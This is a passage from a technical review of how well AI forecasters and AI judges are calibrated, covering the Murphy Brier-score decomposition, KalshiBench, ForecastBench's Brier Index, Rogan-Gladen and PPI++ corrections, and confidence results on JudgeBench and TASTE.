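The fall in RES needs the same check, because part of it could come from the change in the base rate. For a forecaster that uses two probabilities and starts with a RES of 0.048, that change alone would lower RES to roughly 0.040 to 0.046. The reported 0.034 is lower than that, so Opus may have separated the later cases less well. The evidence is modest because the 95% intervals for RES overlap (0.040 to 0.061 before, 0.027 to 0.045 after), as do those for REL.

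If the change is real, memorization could explain it. A model that has partly memorized an event's outcome would separate cases better, and might also produce overconfident probabilities. Harder questions could also reduce RES, and the three terms can't distinguish these explanations.

The table also labels the model only as "Opus", which leaves some doubt about the version. The later score is close to the 0.192 of Opus 4.6 in the study's main results, but the earlier score matches neither version, since both scored 0.211 there. Within-bin terms could cause this mismatch. In the main results, Opus 4.6 improved by 0.019, and the fall in UNC still accounts for nearly all of that.

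### What KalshiBench measured

The most striking evidence of overconfidence comes from KalshiBench, a set of questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models without search on 300 questions that resolved after 1 October 2025, 40% of them yes. All five were overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than always forecasting the base rate. GPT-5.2, run with extended reasoning, did worst, with an ECE of 0.395 and a Brier score of 0.433.

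Much of this result probably comes from how the models reported their confidence. The prompt asked them for a yes or no, then for their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". But it also said that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. A model that is 90% sure of "no" should write 10, but could easily write 90.

Each model's published accuracy and F1, a measure that combines two kinds of classification error, together imply how often it answered yes. If the numbers the models gave were probabilities of yes, about as many of them should be above 50%.

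| Model | "Yes" answers (approximate) | Numbers above 50% | Reported Brier score | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 | 123 | 0.227 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95 | 257 | 0.339 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 | 180 | 0.346 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 80 | 222 | 0.347 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70 | 299 | 0.433 | 0.395 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 passes. GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 230 times but gave a number below 50% only once, so most of its numbers must express confidence in "no". Nel's reliability table still treats them as probabilities of yes. The table's "accuracy" column for GPT-5.2 averages 40%, which is the share of questions that resolved yes, but the model's answers were right 65% of the time.

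The same problem explains an apparent contradiction between two tables. The reliability table shows that GPT-5.2 was right 34% of the time when it was more than 90% confident, but another table shows that only 28% of those answers were wrong.

GPT-5.2 still looks overconfident after a correction, but much less so. Its average confidence in its answers was 80%, 15 percentage points above its accuracy. The published averages imply a Brier score of about 0.25, close to the 0.24 that a constant forecast would get. Nel concludes that extended reasoning made calibration worse, but the ranking that supports this may mostly reflect which models followed the format. A fair test would also need to include GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning.

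The bins for Claude Opus 4.5 do appear to contain probabilities of yes, so one can calculate the components that Nel doesn't report. REL is 0.020, RES is 0.034 and UNC is 0.241, and REL − RES + UNC equals the reported score of 0.227. Ferro and Fricker's correction reduces REL to 0.012 and RES to 0.027, so the model separates cases a little, but miscalibration cancels almost half of that benefit.

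Its probabilities were too extreme. Events it gave about 5% happened 19% of the time, and events it gave about 95% happened 70% of the time, although that top group had only 20 forecasts. The best-fitting straight line through the bins has a slope of 0.6.

### Forecasts made with the market price in view

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects forecasts before events resolve. Every model received the same search results and the current market prices. Across 1,367 events, many models had small calibration errors.

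The prices make this result hard to compare with KalshiBench, because a model could be well calibrated just by copying them. The structure of the questions could also lower the error. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes/no markets, about 53 per event, such as one for each team that might win a championship. At most one team can win, so most of these outcomes are unlikely. If a model gives 4% to outcomes that happen 2% of the time, its forecasts are double the actual rate, but the gap that counts toward ECE is only two percentage points.

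Yang and colleagues also found weaknesses that can exist even when calibration error is small. Models recalled past events inaccurately, misinterpreted some sources, and incorporated new information more slowly than the markets as an event approached. All of these could reduce discrimination.

### Overconfident or too timid?

The AIA Forecaster became more accurate when its developers pushed its probabilities away from 0.5, which suggests that it was underconfident. Claude Opus 4.5's probabilities on KalshiBench would have needed to move toward 0.5 instead. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

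| Study | Models | Information given | Forecast scored | Fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | Claude Opus 4.5 | Question and resolution rules | Single | Too extreme |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Question and background | Single | Too high overall |
| Yang and colleagues | Many | Search results and market prices | Single | Small calibration errors |
| *AIA Forecaster* | Usually o3 | Search | Average of ten | Too timid |

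Some of the disagreement is about words. Spiro calls models overconfident in the middle of the scale because events they gave about 50% happened less often than that. This is overprediction, and lowering those forecasts, which moves them away from 0.5, would help. On average, GPT-4o's probabilities were 12 percentage points too high, Gemini's 14 and Claude's 7. This bias accounts for about 0.014 of GPT-4o's Brier score of 0.183. The models may have known some of the outcomes from training, so these figures don't measure pure forecasting.

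The AIA Forecaster also differs in that it averages several forecasts. This may be why it was underconfident, since the same correction made single forecasts from GPT-5.1 slightly worse.

The mix of questions could produce both results without any change in the forecaster. Suppose a model picks the more likely outcome and always gives it a probability of 0.8. It would look overconfident on hard questions, where it picks correctly 65% of the time, and underconfident on easy ones, where it picks correctly 95% of the time. The models on KalshiBench were right on 64–69% of the questions. The AIA Forecaster's questions came from ForecastBench, where about half of the market questions now have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 1.

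Access to search changes how hard a question is for a model. An election, for example, is hard to forecast without any information about the candidates but may be easy with yesterday's polls. If the model doesn't lower its confidence when it lacks such information, it will be more overconfident without search than with it. Without search, the AIA Forecaster scored worse than it would have by always forecasting 0.5, which is consistent with such overconfidence.

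These results don't establish what makes forecasts too confident or too timid. Nel suggests that training on human feedback makes models too confident, while *AIA Forecaster* suggests that it makes them too timid. Testing either idea would require comparing the same model before and after that training. To separate the other explanations, researchers would need to give one model the same questions with and without search, and with and without the market price, and compare the slopes of the reliability curves for single and averaged forecasts. The studies in the table each changed several of these conditions at once.

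### What the Brier Index and difficulty adjustment correct

ForecastBench ranks systems by the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A perfect forecaster scores 100%, and one who always says 0.5 scores 50%. The square root makes the scale easier to read but doesn't change the ranking. Forecasters A and B both score 50%. Perfect recalibration would raise A to only 51% but B to 55%, and the index doesn't show this difference.

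Kučinskas and colleagues say that the index is strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader's comment on the post correctly disputes this. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score then varies little around its expected value.

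A second adjustment allows for forecasters answering different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, explains how it works for market questions on the main leaderboard. ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error on each question, then adds a constant C, the market's average error over all the questions:

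adjusted score = mean of [(x − y)² − (m − y)²] + C

Here m is the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 market questions, on which the market scored 0.1003. With C, the market's overall average, at 0.0769, their adjusted score was 0.0596 and their index 75.6%. Their unadjusted score is worse than the market's overall average, even though they beat the market on the questions they answered.

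The constant C changes as new questions resolve, so index values from different dates aren't comparable. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market were unchanged. Changes in C also affect the ratios between scores. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and called the AI's error about 50% larger. With August's constant, the same 0.02 gap would make the AI's error about 33% larger.

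The adjustment also favors forecasters who answer more of the questions on which the market's error is large. When the market's error on a question is higher by 0.1, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.067. Dominus estimates that this bias hardly affects the comparison with superforecasters. The weights may matter more, because the overall score gives the set of market questions and the set of dataset questions equal weight. Each of the superforecasters' 57 market questions therefore counts about nine times as much as one of their 521 dataset questions.

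### How much the systems add to the market

Systems on the main leaderboard have access to a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own runs of the same models with and without this price.

| Forecast | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model without the price | 51.5% | 0.235 |
| Typical model with the price | 68.1% | 0.102 |
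| The price itself | 70.9% | 0.085 |

Seeing the market price greatly improved the models' forecasts, but they would have scored even better by repeating it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the due date, a more recent price than the one they saw. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, with leads of 0.022 and 0.017 that were significant only without that correction.

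Murphy's terms could show where such a lead comes from. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that UNC cancels when a forecaster and the market answer the same questions, which leaves

lead = (RES of forecaster − RES of market) + (REL of market − REL of forecaster)

A system that found evidence the traders missed would gain the first part, while one that corrected a bias in market prices would gain only the second. The two systems could have the same lead and the same rank, but only the one with new evidence would give a user information that recalibrated prices would not. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have so far illustrated the split only with simulated agents.

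The published results allow very different amounts of diagnosis.

| Source | What it publishes | What a reader can diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | REL, RES and UNC for one Claude Opus model | Calibration, discrimination and base rate |
| Nel | Reliability bins with counts | The same, but only where the numbers are probabilities of yes |
| Spiro | Brier score, average bias and ECE | Overall bias, and the average size of the calibration gaps |
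| Metaculus | Differences in total score | Which side did better, by type of question |
| ForecastBench | Adjusted totals and the individual forecasts | Only the ranking from the totals, but all three terms from the forecasts |

The errors of the newest and strongest systems are therefore the least understood, though the data needed to study them on ForecastBench are already public. The paired runs with and without the market price would be a good place to start.

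## What the diagnostics show about AI judges

Most tests of AI judges record yes-or-no verdicts rather than probabilities. Calibration can't be measured from these verdicts, but a judge's hit rate and false alarm rate show how far the share of answers it passes is from the share that should pass. Researchers disagree about whether those two rates stay the same when the judge grades different answers, and each side's assumption has failed in at least one experiment. Tests that record a judge's confidence mostly find it too high.

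### How a judge shrinks differences

Suppose B works as a judge and passes every answer to which it gives a probability above 0.5. The event is that the answer is correct. B passes 75% of correct answers and 33% of incorrect ones, as in its first record. If θ is the true share of correct answers, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the reported pass rate is

p = θH + (1 − θ)F = F + (H − F)θ

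B passes 50% of the answers when 40% are correct and 37.5% when 10% are correct. A team that watched only B's pass rate would think quality had fallen by 12.5 percentage points, when it had fallen by 30.

Solving the equation for θ gives the formula that earlier recovered B's new base rate of 0.1 from its forecasts alone. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a correction for disease screening:

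θ = (p − F) / (H − F)

The denominator, hit rate minus false alarm rate, is Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that J is the factor by which a judge shrinks true differences. B's J is 0.417, so it shrank the 30-point difference to 12.5 points. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If J is 0, the judge passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its pass rate stays the same however many answers are correct.

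Shrinkage also makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. B's pass rate is right only when 57% of the answers are correct. It is too high when fewer are correct and too low when more are.

Choosing a judge by its accuracy can therefore be a mistake. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. The first judge caught 76% of these violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge was more accurate (90% against 85%) because most responses were acceptable, but the first had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

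However, the first judge's advantage is smaller than it looks, because it flags more responses and its counts vary more from sample to sample. Dividing each J by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for the first judge and 1.53 for the second, so they would need about the same number of responses to detect a given difference. The higher J matters more when the test set is large and sampling noise is small.

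### What the correction costs in labels

The correction requires the judge's hit and false alarm rates, and estimating them requires answers with trusted labels. Statistics computed without labels can't replace these rates. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists. A common reliability coefficient was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct verdicts (0.5231), so it described the set of answers and not the judge. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the labels showed that it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

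Lee and colleagues, who released their study in November 2025, combine the uncertainty from the judged answers with the uncertainty from the labelled ones. With n judged answers, m₀ labelled incorrect answers and m₁ labelled correct ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ² H(1 − H)/m₁ ] / J²

This formula gives the earlier standard error of 0.16 for B's corrected rate of 0.10, and so a simple 95% interval from 0 to about 0.41. Running B on an unlimited number of new answers would lower the standard error only to 0.13. When few answers are correct, the term with F is the largest, so labelling more incorrect answers lowers the standard error most. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labelled answers of each kind to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

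A test of the method used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and a random 10% of the human votes served as labels. Over 100 random splits, the raw win rates of six models were biased, while the corrected rates had an average bias near zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

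If people must label answers anyway, it may be better to estimate the pass rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge helps, assuming it can process unlimited answers for free. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, its J must be at least 0.71 even in the most favourable case, when half the answers are correct. None of seven judges met the condition on the Chatbot Arena comparisons in the study, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

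### One set of labels for two models

Evaluation costs less if a team can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) shows how reusing them can go wrong.

Suppose two models are both correct 40% of the time, but the second model's mistakes are more plausible, so B passes 43% of its incorrect answers, compared with 33% of the first model's. B's pass rates are then 50% for the first model and 56% for the second. Correcting both rates with B's error rates on the first model divides the false lead of 6 points by J, which is 0.417, and so increases it to 14 points. The correction amplifies any difference in how the judge treats the two models, and the amplification is greater when J is lower.

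Fiedler found a severe case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B's actual accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma 3's lead, with 95% intervals.

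| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −0.13 (−0.17 to −0.08) | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.06) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.19) | −0.22 (−0.34 to −0.12) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | 0.00 (−0.64 to 0.53) | −0.07 (−0.64 to 0.35) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.24) | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.22) |

With shared labels, the correction gave the wrong sign with high apparent confidence and was worse than no correction. Separate labels removed the false confidence but left the intervals too wide to use. PPI++ got the sign right, though its estimates were about three times too large.

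PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in the labelled sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. For B with 40% of answers correct, the best λ is 0.4. Fiedler proves that if the labels come from a different model, λ must instead be 1/J, which is 2.4 for B, and PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction.

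Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference between the two Js, with intervals. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out using shared labels, but a difference near zero doesn't make them safe. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet Gemma still appeared 6 to 9 points worse after the shared correction.

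### What stays constant when the answers change

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's hit and false alarm rates stay constant, while the main rival approach assumes that a given score keeps the same meaning. These are the two assumptions about base-rate shifts described earlier, and B shows how much the result depends on the choice between them. Landesberg and Narayan take the rival approach in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). They fit an isotonic curve from a judge's graded scores to trusted labels, sometimes with response length as a second input, and then average the corrected scores over all the new answers.

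| What stays the same for B | Answers B passes | True share correct | Rogan-Gladen estimate | Estimate from corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit and false alarm rates | 37.5% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Share correct after each score | 25% | 30% | −20% | 30% |

Each method is exact when its own assumption holds and far off when the other method's assumption holds instead. Users can tell that something is wrong when they see −20%, because that value is impossible, but they could easily miss the error in 35%, which looks reasonable.

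Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with Rogan-Gladen on 9,999 pairs from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the same number of labels for each method. Their method had a typical error of 0.004, against 0.061 for Rogan-Gladen with the best threshold, and its intervals were about nine times narrower. Both methods' intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. The judge's average J was 0.41, so Rogan-Gladen multiplied every sampling error by more than two. Rogan-Gladen also discarded the difference between a confident verdict and an uncertain one.

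Changing the share of positive labels in the labelled sample reversed the result. The true share in the test set stayed at about 51%. When the labelled sample had 30% or 70% positive labels, the corrected scores were off by 14 percentage points in the same direction, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. This finding is more convincing because it counts against the researchers' own method. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation.

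Neither experiment shows that hit and false alarm rates are constant in practice, though. Lee and colleagues assumed constant rates in their simulation, and changing the mix of positive and negative labels doesn't change the judge's error rate on either kind. Fiedler's biology questions are a counterexample, since the same judge had very different error rates on two models' answers.

The same judge score can also mean different things for different sets of responses. In their main benchmark, Landesberg and Narayan used 4,961 prompts and five sets of responses, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5's scores as the truth. They used one set to learn a curve that predicts GPT-5's scores from the judge's. The curve worked for three other sets, including responses from a larger model, but it overrated deliberately unhelpful responses by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on code,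 GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own outputs were also significantly biased.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing their assumption on each new model by labelling 50 to 200 of its answers and checking whether the average gap between label and corrected score is zero. If it isn't, they refit the curve or refuse to report a level. On B's new record, 50 labels would easily reveal the error, because the 25-point gap is nearly six times its standard error. But the same 50 labels would estimate the true share directly, so B's verdicts would add little. The check also covers only the average, so it can miss errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

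Both sides therefore need some labels from each new model. A user who only wants to rank models may need fewer corrections. In the main benchmark, the judge's raw scores ordered 91% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 94% after calibration. But the raw intervals contained the true levels in none of the 50 repetitions.

### Confidence on JudgeBench

In 2025, Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. In the main test, each judge stated its confidence in the answer it chose, with the randomness of its replies set to zero. The table shows seven of the judges. Its last column gives the Brier score each would get if it always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy.

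| Judge | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Accuracy + ECE | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4 | 11.8 | 89.2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 88.9 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 | 90.3 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 82.3 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 89.5 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 89.0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
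| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 94.5 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Of the 14 judges, only Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 stated confidence levels that scored better than a constant confidence would have. For the other 12, a user would have been better off ignoring the stated confidence and assuming the judge's average accuracy each time.

The fourth column suggests why. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence. This sum is between 82 and 95 for 13 of the 14 judges. They probably stated about 90% confidence regardless of their accuracy, so the large differences in ECE mostly reflect differences in accuracy. A low ECE in this test is therefore weak evidence that a judge states lower confidence when it is wrong.

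The lowest accuracies call for some caution. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so Mistral-Nemo's 20% is far too low to be bad luck. Either the model reliably chose the wrong answer, which is hard to believe, or the scoring also counted something else as an error, such as a tie, an unreadable reply or a verdict that changed with the order of the answers. In the second case, the stated confidence and the recorded outcome would refer to different events, and part of the measured overconfidence would come from the scoring.

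These models are no longer current, but a small pilot in *Represented but misread*, by Laubrock (2026), tested newer ones on a different task, recognizing which German chat messages an AI had written. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had written the AI messages, but Opus called at most 14% of its own messages AI, and GPT-5.4 at most 7%. Opus's confidence ratings still had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, which means it usually rated AI messages as more AI-like than human ones. Its threshold for calling a message AI was much too strict, and a looser one would have caught more of them. GPT-5.4-mini's AUC was only 0.20 to 0.34, so changing its threshold would not have made it useful.

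### Stated base rates and answer order

Laubrock's main study, from November 2026, separates these two faults with signal detection theory. It covers six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Laubrock measured the log odds each model gave to the answer "AI", then calculated sensitivity (d′) from the AUC of those log odds and the criterion from the verdicts they implied.

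Changing the order in which the prompt names the two possible answers should affect only the criterion, and so should stating what share of the texts came from an AI. Before post-training, OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI with one order and none with the other. The stated share was 20%, 50% or 80%, and raising it from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons. Some models gave the same verdict for nearly every text, so their criterion could barely shift. Sensitivity stayed roughly the same under both changes, as the theory predicts.

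By the prior correction, raising the base rate stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% should multiply a model's odds by 16, so that its probability for a text with no other evidence goes from 0.2 to 0.8. Models without post-training reacted too little, and most post-trained ones reacted too much. For example, a model that multiplied the odds by only 4 would move that probability from 0.33 to 0.67, and one that multiplied them by 64 would move it from 0.11 to 0.89. Stating the base rate in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for applying the prior correction to recalibrated probabilities.

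Post-training also lowered sensitivity (d′), by an average of 0.34 across the six model families when the prompt was the same (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Only 8 of 18 combinations of model and text type showed this drop with all three versions of the prompt. But post-training corrected several models' answers on a different task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

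Some models scored well below chance. On the newspaper segments, post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01, equivalent to an AUC of 0.24. Probes on the models' activations had a median d′ of 2.66 on the same segments, so the activations contained information that distinguished the texts. But simple word counts also separated the texts almost perfectly, so the probes don't show that the models had any special ability to recognize authorship.

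Even if reversing Qwen3's verdicts works on one set of texts, it may not work on others. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chat messages, the probes ranked the messages in reverse, because features that marked AI writing in one set marked human writing in the other. Similarly, fine-tuning OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved its judgments of newspapers and textbooks but inverted its judgments of chats.

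### Verdicts close to chance on research proposals

Judging research is harder, and the labels are less certain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals on which they reported strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 matched the labels on 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

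With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from 50% to 70%, and its score is not clearly better than guessing. Its score is also the highest of several models' scores, and if ten judges guessed independently, the highest score would average about 58%. The gap between Fable 5's score and the human figure is better established because it is more than three standard errors, although the human figure is also an estimate.

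In November 2026, Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found that two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. A single model would have to score about 39% or less for guessing to be an unlikely explanation. The drop from Fable 5's 60% to a score near 50% could also be random variation, so the rerun doesn't prove that newer models judge research worse. But it does make it less likely that Fable 5's score was the start of a steady improvement.

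Recalibration can do little for such a judge. If a judge is right 60% of the time and equally confident about every pair, perfect recalibration gives its choice a probability of 0.6 and a Brier score of 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. At human accuracy, the score would be 0.18. If a judge is right only half the time, recalibration changes all its probabilities to 0.5, which removes the overconfidence but leaves no basis for choosing between the options. The Rogan-Gladen correction also fails here because J is near zero.

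If a judge really is worse than chance, a user could reverse its choices after confirming on new pairs that the reversed choices beat chance. A judge that scores only slightly below 50% would probably still be no better than chance when reversed.

### What accuracy and ECE leave out

Suppose two judges each choose the right answer in 80 of 100 pairs. The first always states 80% confidence. The second states 100% for 50 pairs, all of which it gets right, and 60% for the other 50, of which it gets 30 right. Both have an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of zero, but the first has a RES of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, while the second has a RES of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.12. If people rechecked each judge's 50 least certain pairs, they would find all 20 of the second judge's mistakes but only about half of the first's.

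Adding the Brier score to accuracy and ECE lets us bound RES. Accuracy determines UNC. REL averages the squares of the gaps that ECE averages, so it can't be smaller than the square of ECE. Tian and colleagues also report the largest gap in any bin, and REL can't exceed ECE times that gap. Murphy's identity then gives a range for RES (including any within-bin terms).

The range for DeepSeek-R1 is about 0.06 to 0.10, so its confidence did separate right choices from wrong ones. The range for Qwen3 is 0.03 to 0.09. These two judges have almost the same accuracy and ECE but clearly different Brier scores. Because their ranges overlap, we can't tell from the published numbers which one discriminates better. The lower limit for GPT-4o is close to zero.

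Full decompositions appear to be rare for judges. Tian and colleagues report seven measures for each model, but none isolates discrimination. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) prove upper limits on the Brier scores of five safety judges and present these limits as covering both accuracy and calibration. But a limit on the total can't show whether a high score comes from poor accuracy or poor calibration, just as 0.25 could not distinguish A from B.

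Even a good decomposition of the whole record can hide opposite errors in different groups, because they can cancel out. A judge that favours long answers may be overconfident when the longer answer is worse and underconfident when it is better, yet have little error on average. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats preferences for position, length and the judge's own model family as miscalibration within such groups, and corrects them together.

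Tian and colleagues recorded each judge's confidence in its own choice, so even a full decomposition would show only how well that confidence predicts whether the choice is correct. If they published the probability the judge gave to a fixed answer in each pair, along with the order of the answers and the correct label, readers could also calculate how well the judge tells good answers from bad.
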